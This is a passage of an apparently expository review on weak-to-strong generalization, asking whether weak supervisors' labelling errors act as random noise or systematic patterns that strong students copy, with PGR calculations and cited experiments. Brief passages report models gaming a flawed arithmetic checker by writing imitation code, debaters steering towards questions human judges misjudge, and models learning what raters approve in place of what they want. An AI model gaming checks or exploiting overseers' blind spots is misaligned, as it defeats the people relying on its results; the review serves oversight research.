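# Noise-like and systematic errors in weak supervisors of different strength

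## Weak supervisors, strong students and what it means for an error to be noise

Weak-to-strong learning trains a machine-learning model, the strong student, on answers from a less capable model, the weak supervisor. Usually the stronger model teaches the weaker one. AI safety researchers study the reverse case as a stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves and will make mistakes in their judgements. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. Their students regularly outperformed the supervisors whose labels they had trained on, a result called weak-to-strong generalization.

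It is not obvious why this happens, since a student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them. Part of the explanation must be that some mistakes are easier to copy than others.

### The setup

An experimenter starts with a small pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of general text, and finetunes it (trains it further) on examples with correct labels. This small model, the supervisor, labels new examples. The experimenter then finetunes a larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, without showing it the correct ones. Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half so that the supervisor never labelled an example it had trained on.

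They also finetuned the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have managed with perfect teaching. The student usually lands somewhere between supervisor and ceiling, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) gives its position:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor, a much older and smaller model, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about a tenth.

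The 22 language tasks each had two classes of roughly equal size, so guessing scores 50% and a supervisor at 52% has learned almost nothing. The supervisors gave soft labels, which assign a probability to each class instead of picking one. A label that puts 0.55 on the wrong class and one that puts 0.95 on it are the same mistake after rounding, but the second moves the student much further.

### The conjecture

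The conjecture is that as supervisors get stronger, their mistakes become less random and easier for a student to learn. A very small model has learned so little of the task that its mistakes are roughly random, and the student averages them away. A stronger supervisor makes fewer mistakes, but they come from half-right rules. It makes them repeatedly and confidently on inputs with shared features, and the student learns them along with everything else. Below, a noise-like error is one that the student cannot predict from the input, so it tends to cancel over many similar examples, and a systematic error is one that recurs on inputs with shared features, so a student can learn it as a rule.

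If the conjecture holds, accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a supervisor, and a more accurate supervisor could even write labels that are worse to learn from. It is already fairly clear that equally accurate labels can differ in how useful they are to a student. Burns and colleagues saw this when they held label accuracy fixed and varied only which labels were wrong. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove it for linear students and squared error. In two constructed cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. It is harder to predict which kind of error is worse for the student. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares a medical vision model's own labelling errors with random errors at the same rate. Students did worse with the model's errors than with random ones on two image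 benchmarks, and slightly better on a third, a set of chest X-rays.

The conjecture also affects how far the experimental results apply to human supervisors, whose mistakes are presumably systematic. Burns and colleagues list a possible mismatch between model errors and human errors as one limitation of their setup.

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of the noise-like share of supervisor errors across supervisor sizes. The evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes, and it supports at least four positions: errors become systematic as supervisors improve, even the smallest supervisors err systematically, stronger models make less consistent errors on hard tasks, and the question can't be answered without specifying the student.

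### Kinds of label noise

Research on learning from bad labels classifies noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. A survey, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), writes the simpler kinds as a table of probabilities $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the chance that an example of true class $i$ is labeled $j$. Under uniform noise at rate $\tau$ with $c$ classes, the label is correct with probability $1-\tau$, and each wrong label has probability $\tau/(c-1)$. Under class-dependent noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others. A wolf may be more likely to be labeled "dog" than "cat", but these probabilities are the same for every picture of a wolf. Under input-dependent noise, the probabilities also depend on the input, so a blurred picture can be more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*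 (2026) writes this label distribution as $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the observed label, $y$ is the true label and $x$ is the input.

Class-dependent noise can make a student less accurate than its supervisor, even when the errors are random within each class. For example, a supervisor that correctly labels 95% of positive examples and 25% of negative ones is 60% accurate on balanced data. But it labels three-quarters of the negative examples as positive, so a student that learns the majority label for each class will call everything positive and be only 50% accurate.

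Burns and colleagues describe the errors of weak supervisors as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Supervisors of any size have instance-dependent errors almost by definition. A trained model computes its label from the input, so its errors depend on the input too. The standard taxonomy therefore puts all supervisors in the same category, although their errors can differ in how hard they are for a student to learn.

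### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Researchers use at least three different criteria for calling an error random, or noise, and a result based on one criterion does not carry over to the others.

One test is resampling, which means running the same supervisor again on the same input to see whether the error goes away. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do this with fixed models, generally taking 30 or more answers per question. They split the error into bias, which comes from the model's typical answer, and variance, which comes from variation around that answer, and call the variance share error-incoherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that a model which answers every question correctly eight times out of nine scores as maximally incoherent, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. A model's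 incoherence score can therefore rise just because it gets more questions mostly right.

Resampling would show no variation in many weak-to-strong labels, because they involve no random draw. In the language experiments, the soft labels are probabilities computed directly from the input. For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used the move that the supervisor rated most likely. A second run therefore repeats every error, whatever the supervisor's size.

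Another test is to retrain the supervisor with a different random seed, the number that fixes such things as initial weights and the order of examples, and check which errors return. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, finetuned RoBERTa-large, a mid-sized language model, with five seeds per task. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, average accuracy was 73.2% and two runs agreed on 67.6% of items. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy was 68.4% and agreement 79.1%. These figures imply that a mistake in one run recurred in another about 40% of the time on COPA and 67% on WiC, compared with 27% and 32% if the errors were unrelated. So the same model can make mostly seed-specific mistakes on one task and mostly repeatable ones on another, even when its accuracy on the two is not very different.

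The closest thing to a measurement across model sizes also uses retraining. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained 50 models at each of five sizes of BERT, an early language model, and split the average error on a sentence-inference task by source. The last column is calculated from their numbers.

| Model size | Consistent error | From pretraining seed | From finetuning seed | Seed-dependent share |
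|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 21% |
| Small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 23% |
| Medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 26% |
| Base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 28% |
| Large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 31% |

The seed-dependent share of error rises with model size, contrary to the conjecture. It rises because the consistent part shrinks, while the amount of seed-dependent error hardly changes (0.053 for the smallest models, 0.050 for the largest). Error from the pretraining seed falls with size on this task, while error from the finetuning seed grows. The fall fits a finding by Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, that the predictions of larger language models from different seeds converge again late in training, while those of smaller ones never do. None of this work involved a student, and even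 the smallest BERT was right about 74% of the time, so the work didn't cover the near-chance supervisors that the conjecture is mostly about.

The effect of a supervisor's errors on the student depends on the prediction test, which is whether this student can tell from the input where the supervisor will go wrong. An error can count as noise by another test but not by this one. Suppose that a small supervisor finetuned with one seed learns the rule that longer answers are correct, and with another seed learns that shorter ones are. Its errors change with retraining, so they are noise by that test. But the student trains on the labels from a single run, where length predicts the errors perfectly. Errors can also be repeatable but unpredictable. A LessWrong post, *weak to strong generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The typos are in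 the same place at every reading, but the reader still cannot predict them.

The same post argues that a strong enough student, with enough data, would eventually learn the weak model's errors. If so, whether an error is noise or a learnable pattern depends on the student's strength and the amount of data.

Retraining and prediction do meet in theory. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a bound of the form

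$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{supervisor}} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

where the misfit is the expected disagreement between student and supervisor. The leftover term $\epsilon$ vanishes when the student matches the average of all the supervisors, over the randomness of training, that could have led to it. A student that sits near this average has shed whatever was peculiar to its own supervisor. In the case of the length rule it would have copied the peculiarity instead.

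### How averaging works, in numbers

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found that image-recognition networks tend to predict the commonest label among the training examples near the input. Scattered errors rarely win such a local vote. An annotator who marks every poodle as a cat wins it wherever there are poodles. For two classes, a group of $n$ similar examples and a supervisor that is right with probability $p$, their formula for the chance that the majority label is correct reduces to

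$$Q = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose a supervisor that is right 60% of the time labels groups of 100 inputs that the student treats alike. If its errors are scattered at random, each group has 60 correct labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The correct labels fail to form a majority only when there are 50 or fewer, which happens in 2.7% of groups. A student that learns the majority label is therefore right about 97% of the time, which gives a PGR of 0.93 against a ceiling of 100%.

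If the same number of errors instead fills four whole groups out of every ten, the majority is right only in the other six, so the student scores 60% and the PGR is zero. More data of the same kind doesn't improve the score. Drory and colleagues found a similar result on handwritten digits. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy was about 100% when the errors were scattered and about 80% when they were concentrated.

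Real supervisors probably fall in between. If a supervisor gets two groups in ten entirely wrong and is right 75% of the time in the rest, its accuracy is still 60%, and half of its errors are scattered. The student gets 80% of groups right, for a PGR of 0.5. In this idealised world, PGR equals the noise-like share of the supervisor's errors.

That stops being true when the supervisor's accuracy is close to chance. At 52% accuracy, a group of 100 examples has 52 correct labels on average, two more than an even split, with a standard deviation of five. Even if every error is scattered, the majority is right in only about 62% of groups, and the PGR is 0.2. In groups of 10,000, the majority is wrong about three times in 100,000. The group size needed grows with the inverse square of the margin above 50%, so the 52% supervisor needs about 2,500 examples per group to match the 60% supervisor with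 100. A low PGR from a tiny supervisor can therefore mean either that its errors are systematic or that they are pure noise and the student had too little data. Burns and colleagues found that PGR on language tasks rises with the size of the supervisor, which either explanation would predict. *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* analyzes the limiting case in which the supervisor's labels approach random guessing.

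Concentrating some of the errors can even help when data is limited. Suppose the 52% supervisor is always wrong on one group in five and right 65% of the time on the others. With groups of 100, the student reaches 80%, compared with 62% when the errors are scattered, because the other groups then have fewer wrong labels. A similar effect may explain the chest X-ray result, though this is a guess.

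These figures count ties as failures; settling ties by coin flip raises 97% to 98% and 62% to about 65%. They also assume that all inputs in a group share one correct answer, that scattered errors are independent, and that the student follows the majority instead of memorising individual labels. The figures are for hard labels. With soft labels, the student averages probabilities, so the right class can win even when most labels favour the wrong one. If 60 labels in a group put 0.55 on the wrong class and 40 put 0.95 on the right one, the right class averages 0.65 and wins. If the 60 wrong labels put 0.95 on the wrong class instead, the right class averages 0.41 and loses.

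## What students do with random errors and with structured ones

If students follow the most common label among similar inputs, they should copy concentrated errors but not scattered ones. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their 2023 paper, the founding study of weak-to-strong generalization, by constructing labels with controlled errors. These experiments are still the most direct evidence on how the kind of error affects the student, but they don't settle whether large and small supervisors make different kinds of error.

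### Probes that can copy their supervisor exactly

The simplest experiment uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a fixed network's internal activations. Burns and colleagues ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and used each of its activations as a feature. Each supervisor, $M_k$, was a probe that used only the first $k$ features. The student used those features and others, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and then assigned hard labels to another 13,000.

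Students trained on these labels barely improved on their supervisors. On test questions they agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have shared many of its errors.

Burns and colleagues then flipped enough of the correct labels at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

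The third version mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from $M_{300}$, a probe with 300 features. A student with all the features ended up close to the accuracy $M_{300}$ had before the flips.

The mixture is the most informative case because real weak labels probably contain both kinds of error, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, which can make its PGR misleading. Suppose $M_{300}$ is right 75% of the time, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the experimenter flips a fifth of the labels at random. The labels are now right 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). A student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.4, even though it is no more accurate than the probe that wrote the original labels. If a tiny supervisor behaves like a better rule plus noise, its students will match the accuracy of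 that rule but not exceed it.

The probe design is close to a worst case because the student can represent every mistake its supervisor makes. A large model finetuned on a small model's labels may not be able to represent them all, and in Li and Cai's theory the student inherits only the part of the error that it can represent.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues also compared several sets of labels on their ordinary language tasks. Every set had the same error rate as a real weak model. They differed only in which labels were wrong:

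- the weak model's own errors
- examples chosen at random
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which that model was most confidently correct

PGR and the course of training both varied enormously between sets. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, learning the signal in the labels without learning the mistakes. With a real weak model's errors, students often generalized well at first, then learned the supervisor's mistakes. With errors on the longest prompts, they started learning the mistakes much sooner.

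In the length case, the labels are wrong on exactly the longest prompts and correct everywhere else. To fit them, a student has to work out the right answer and then invert it whenever the prompt is long. Students learned to do this quickly. Being able to work out the right answer therefore doesn't prevent a student from learning a systematic error, and in this case the student needs that ability to copy the error.

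Students could thus learn real weak-model errors, but more slowly than the length rule, which places these errors between the rule and random noise. Whether such an error acts as noise depends partly on when training stops. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the same sequence in synthetic data. The student first outperforms its supervisor, but with too many training steps its error rises back towards the supervisor's level. A student with a poor starting point never outperformed the supervisor. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report that strong students also overfit wrong labels in mathematics, across three series of language models.

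Early stopping is a difficult remedy to apply because choosing when to stop takes some correct labels, and in weak-to-strong learning these are scarce by assumption. Burns and colleagues had more success with a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards confident predictions even when they contradict the label. It reduced the late overfitting to the weak model's errors.

### Writing the label into the prompt

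A student also learns an error more easily if the input reveals it. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case. They ended every prompt with a sentence in which the writer states an opinion, "correct" or "incorrect", and asks what the model thinks. The opinion always matched the weak model's label, so the student could imitate its supervisor just by reading the end of the prompt.

| Training method | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the label in the prompt |
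|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The supervisor and its mistakes were the same in both columns, and the student still saw the original question. But the student could now predict every label, right or wrong, from the input, and almost all of the generalization disappeared. The 0.046 average has a wide spread (±0.108) because the confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks.

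The test is weaker evidence about half-right rules than it appears from the numbers. A student that reads the label off the prompt doesn't need the question, so it is skipping the task more than learning a structured error. Burns and colleagues were instead worried that future models may be very good at predicting what a human would answer. For such a model, every human label is in effect already in the prompt.

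### Why adding noise does not help

Burns and colleagues tried adding random noise to real weak labels, which could help if students ignore random errors and copy systematic ones. The noise made students imitate those labels less well, especially early in training, but it did not improve their final performance. This is weak evidence by itself, because they mention it only briefly in a list of methods that didn't work and give no figures, but it agrees with the probe mixture result.

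If a supervisor mislabels 90% of a group of similar inputs, flipping a fifth of the group's labels at random leaves 74% of them wrong (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Most of the labels are still wrong, so the student learns the same error, only more slowly.

The conjecture therefore holds only if the noise in tiny supervisors' labels replaces the systematic errors that a larger supervisor makes. A tiny supervisor that made the same systematic errors as a larger one, plus some noise, would be worse in every way.

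### An older argument about human raters

The concern behind these experiments predates them. In *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their answers therefore also predicts their mistakes. A system that learns perfectly from human feedback ends up with a model of what people will approve, which differs from what they want in exactly the cases that people misjudge.

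People who find this too pessimistic sometimes cite *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added many more copies with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still scored above 90% with 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

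The networks needed more clean labels when the proportion of noisy ones was higher. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried structured noise, which is closer to Yudkowsky's point. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, they made some wrong digits more likely than others. Accuracy hardly changed as long as the correct digit remained at least slightly more common than any other label. Favouring the digits that networks most often confuse did slightly less harm than favouring random ones.

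The obvious reply is that the students were accurate only because the right label was more common than any wrong one. At the far end of the scale, the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one, and accuracy fell from near 90% to about 50%. A student that predicts the most common label would be expected to score about 50% there, because it has to choose between two equally common labels. If the wrong label were more common than the right one, accuracy should fall towards zero. On this reading, the experiment supports Yudkowsky, because his claim concerns cases in which most raters would give the wrong answer.

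The theoretical limit is the same. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that, given enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy under uniform noise whenever the noise rate $\tau$ is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes. That is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. The correct label, with frequency $1-\tau$, is more common than each wrong label, with frequency $\tau/(K-1)$, exactly when $\tau < (K-1)/K$.

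The pessimistic reading has a limit, because an error can be regular and easy to describe without ever being the majority verdict. Suppose raters approve a certain kind of confident but wrong answer 30% of the time. A student that predicts the likeliest verdict would still reject such answers. A student that samples its verdicts from the learned probabilities would approve them 30% of the time, so the protection depends on how people use the student. The damage comes from inputs on which the wrong label is the likelier one, and neither Yudkowsky's argument nor the MNIST experiment shows how common those inputs are for human raters.

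The 2017 experiment can't settle that for weak supervisors either, because Rolnick and colleagues let the noise depend only on the true digit, whereas a supervisor's errors also depend on the individual input. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time on a two-class task is well within the limit on average but may be far outside it on every question that contains a negation.

### Equal error rates in newer experiments

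Nobody appears to have repeated the six-way comparison with open language models. The basic weak-to-strong experiment has been run on open models, for example in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which uses 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original tasks. The closest recent evidence on the effect of error structure at a fixed error rate comes from related kinds of training.

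*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupts the labels of a small text dataset in two ways. Symmetric noise replaces a label with a random alternative. Confusable-pair noise always replaces it with one particular wrong option, chosen because a model trained on clean labels tends to rate it as plausible. The accuracy changes given here are in percentage points and cover a finetuned language encoder called Laya and a simple word-frequency classifier.

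| Corrupted labels | Laya | Word-frequency classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, symmetric | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 20%, confusable pairs | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, symmetric | −8.7 | −19.5 |

For Laya, a 20% rate of confusable errors did nearly as much harm as a 40% rate of random ones. The correct label was still the most common in every class, so under the majority rule alone, neither should have caused any loss. But that rule applies when data is plentiful, and this dataset had only 2,818 rows. With limited data, structured errors can do extra damage well before they reach a majority.

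Compared with the word-frequency classifier, Laya roughly halved the damage from random errors but reduced the damage from confusable errors by only about a quarter. A stronger student seems to help more against random errors than against confusable ones, although each Laya figure comes from a single training run.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* compares how a real model's errors and random errors affect students trained on medical images. The model's errors lowered the students' AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random errors did on tissue slides, and by 0.08 to 0.20 more on skin images. On chest X-rays, random errors lowered it more, by 0.03 to 0.04. The paper's explanation is that the model was only good at telling normal scans from abnormal ones, and its coarse labels still carried some information about each of the 15 diagnoses, which random flips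 would have destroyed. Structured errors can evidently be useful when they preserve part of the answer. However, these students were smaller than the model that labelled their data, so this is not weak-to-strong learning.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used weak supervisors and strong students from the open OLMo2 and Qwen3 families. The method trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is right, then keeps only the most trustworthy labels. The figures below are average accuracies over five multiple-choice benchmarks, including SciQ.

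| | OLMo2, 1B teaching 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B teaching 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The OLMo2 supervisor was wrong more often than right, yet training on its labels did not make the student worse. When questions have several options, the right answer can be the most common label even if accuracy is below 50%. But the bad labels removed nearly all of the benefit of training, and the student gained less than one point instead of seven. The Qwen3 student lost only one point to its supervisor's errors. The more accurate supervisor was therefore the better teacher here, although the conjecture might suggest the opposite. This is weak evidence because the comparison is across two model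 families.

The untrained OLMo2 student had already closed about 80% of the gap, measured from the supervisor's accuracy. A high PGR can therefore reflect what the student already knew as well as its ability to recognize the supervisor's errors.

Filtering also changes which questions the student sees. Supervisors tend to be right on easy questions, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit part of their result to an easy-first curriculum. But when Burns and colleagues trained students on only the easier examples, all with correct labels, accuracy on the language tasks generally rose as they included harder ones. Shi and colleagues also warn that discarding wrong labels can leave a student weak on hard questions. So when a supervisor fails on hard inputs, a low PGR does not show whether the student copied those failures or was never taught the hard cases.

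Systematic errors do not always pass to the student, either. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors that rely on misleading cues, such as a grassy background as evidence that an animal is a cow. Examples that break the pattern, such as a cow in the desert, form the minority group. In their regression model, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor if the minority group makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data and of the data it labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to beat the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage shrinks with the square of the difference. Experiments on image benchmarks agreed with the theory. How much a student improves on a given supervisor can therefore depend on which inputs the supervisor labels.

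### When the student can look for the errors

In ordinary weak-to-strong learning, the student trains on a fixed set of inputs, so its answers do not affect how often it sees the supervisor's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and training favours those that score well, including wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems and trained open Qwen and OLMo models against it. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. A checker that systematically rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did more harm. When the checker approved anything containing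 the word "Certainly", performance levelled off below normal. When it approved anything containing "python", models learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer caused only a plateau, while a checker with lopsided errors caused a collapse despite its strictly lower error rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, also concludes that, in general, the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. It adds that tolerance of random errors varies a good deal with the model and the training setup, so random errors are not always harmless.

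Human judges raise the same problem. In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Hilton and Irving consider debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and people settle individual points. They treat the human judge's answers as random draws from a fixed distribution for each question. Asking a question enough times removes the noise, but it doesn't help when the judge usually gets that question wrong, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

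This applies the resampling test to people, so a judge's fixed but arbitrary opinions would count as systematic error here, even though a student could not predict them.

Hilton and Irving suggest assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without knowing which ones. One debater may then overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, and the other wins only with an argument that survives the changes. The difficulty is deciding which set of questions $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar prediction about AI agents doing safety research, which is that optimisation will leave the mistakes that human reviewers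 are least likely to catch.

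## The view that errors become systematic as supervisors improve

Systematic errors usually harm students more than random ones, so it matters whether supervisors' errors become more systematic as the supervisors improve. The argument that they do is that training should remove accidental mistakes first. A model that has barely learned a task makes many of these because of its initial weights or the particular examples it saw. Nothing in the data supports them, so more capacity and data should remove them sooner than mistakes that the data does support. Models trained on much the same web text pick up the same misconceptions, and they can all learn a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. Some questions are also hard for every model. If this argument is right, most of a strong model's remaining mistakes are ones that other strong models also make.

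Almost all the evidence for this view comes from comparing models with each other. It shows fairly convincingly that better models make more similar mistakes. There is much less evidence that a student could learn those mistakes.

### A rising share of common error

Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, states the idea formally, in a working paper about liability for AI-assisted professional services. In slightly different notation, let $g$ be a model's capability, $c$ the rate of errors it has in common with other models, and $u$ the rate at which it errs on everything else for reasons of its own. Its total error $e$ and the common share $s$ are then

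$$e(g) = c(g) + (1-c(g))\,u(g), \qquad s(g) = \frac{c(g)}{e(g)}$$

The view is that $s$ rises with $g$. Bauer assumes this on the strength of two studies discussed below and does not measure it.

Suppose a weak supervisor has a total error rate of 40% and a common error rate of 10%, while a stronger one has rates of 10% and 8%. The stronger supervisor makes fewer common errors, but they make up four-fifths of its errors, compared with a quarter for the weaker one. A student that copied the common errors and averaged away the rest would be 90% accurate with the weaker supervisor and 92% accurate with the stronger one. If the ceiling is 100%, its PGR would fall from 0.75 to 0.2.

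A rising share therefore lowers PGR without making the stronger supervisor a worse teacher. It would be a worse teacher only if common errors became more frequent in absolute terms. That is a much stronger claim, and most of the evidence isn't relevant to it.

Some results count against even the weaker claim. In the example, PGR falls as the supervisor improves, but Burns and colleagues saw it rise on language tasks. The view is consistent with their result only if students of the smallest supervisors had too little data to average the errors away. In the BERT models that Zhong and colleagues retrained, the share of error that was consistent across runs also fell as the models got larger. Consistency across runs is a narrower sense of "common", though, because a mistake can recur in every run of BERT without occurring in any other family of models.

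A result in the view's favour comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true, and counted the false claims that both accepted. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of shared errors is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

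The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce by chance, and the second is the excess. Gorbett and colleagues took each model's verdict both from its stated answer and from a linear probe on its activations. The probes were more accurate, and using them cut the chance overlap from 9.3% of false claims to 5.4%, but cut the excess only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The excess's share of all shared errors therefore rose from 30% to 41%. Because both methods were applied to the same models, this shows that the share can rise with accuracy, but not that it rises with model size.

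### Error consistency and CAPA

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this. Suppose two supervisors answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 70 right, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15.

1. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.70.
2. The agreement expected from their accuracies alone is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.
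3. The error consistency is the excess divided by the largest excess possible, (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29.

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they are always right and wrong together.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues propose a refinement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the models' probabilities as well as their top choices. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For a set $D$ of questions $x$ with options $o$, this is

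$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The expected agreement depends on $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The formula spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If every question has $m$ options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

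If the two supervisors in the example are certain of every answer, their CAPA equals their error consistency, 0.29. If each assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer it chooses, the observed agreement is 0.628 and the expected agreement is 0.551, which gives a CAPA of 0.17. If each assigns 0.6, CAPA is only 0.01. Each supervisor makes the same mistakes in all three cases. CAPA can therefore rise because models become more confident, even if they still get the same questions wrong.

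### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions in 14 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks). They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band, leaving out models from the same developer. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, including in all 14 subjects and most of the reasoning tasks.

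Confidence doesn't explain the whole rise, because error consistency and a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities also rose. But a measure based on the distance between the models' probability distributions showed no clear trend.

Question difficulty could be another explanation, since strong models may mostly fail on the same few hard questions. Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions.

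The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, than among base models. One likely reason is that the instruction-tuned models were trained on similar instruction data. Their overconfidence may be another.

Goel and colleagues checked the effect of architecture by comparing Falcon3 Mamba, which does not use the standard transformer design, with transformers of similar size and accuracy. The table gives the CAPA scores.

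| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

They conclude that architecture probably matters less than training data and finetuning. This conclusion is tentative because the study included so few models, and among the instruction-tuned ones, the transformers did resemble each other most. Base models from different developers were nearly independent. Weak-to-strong supervisors usually start out as base models, but finetuning them on the same task may make them more alike.

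Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, which is how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
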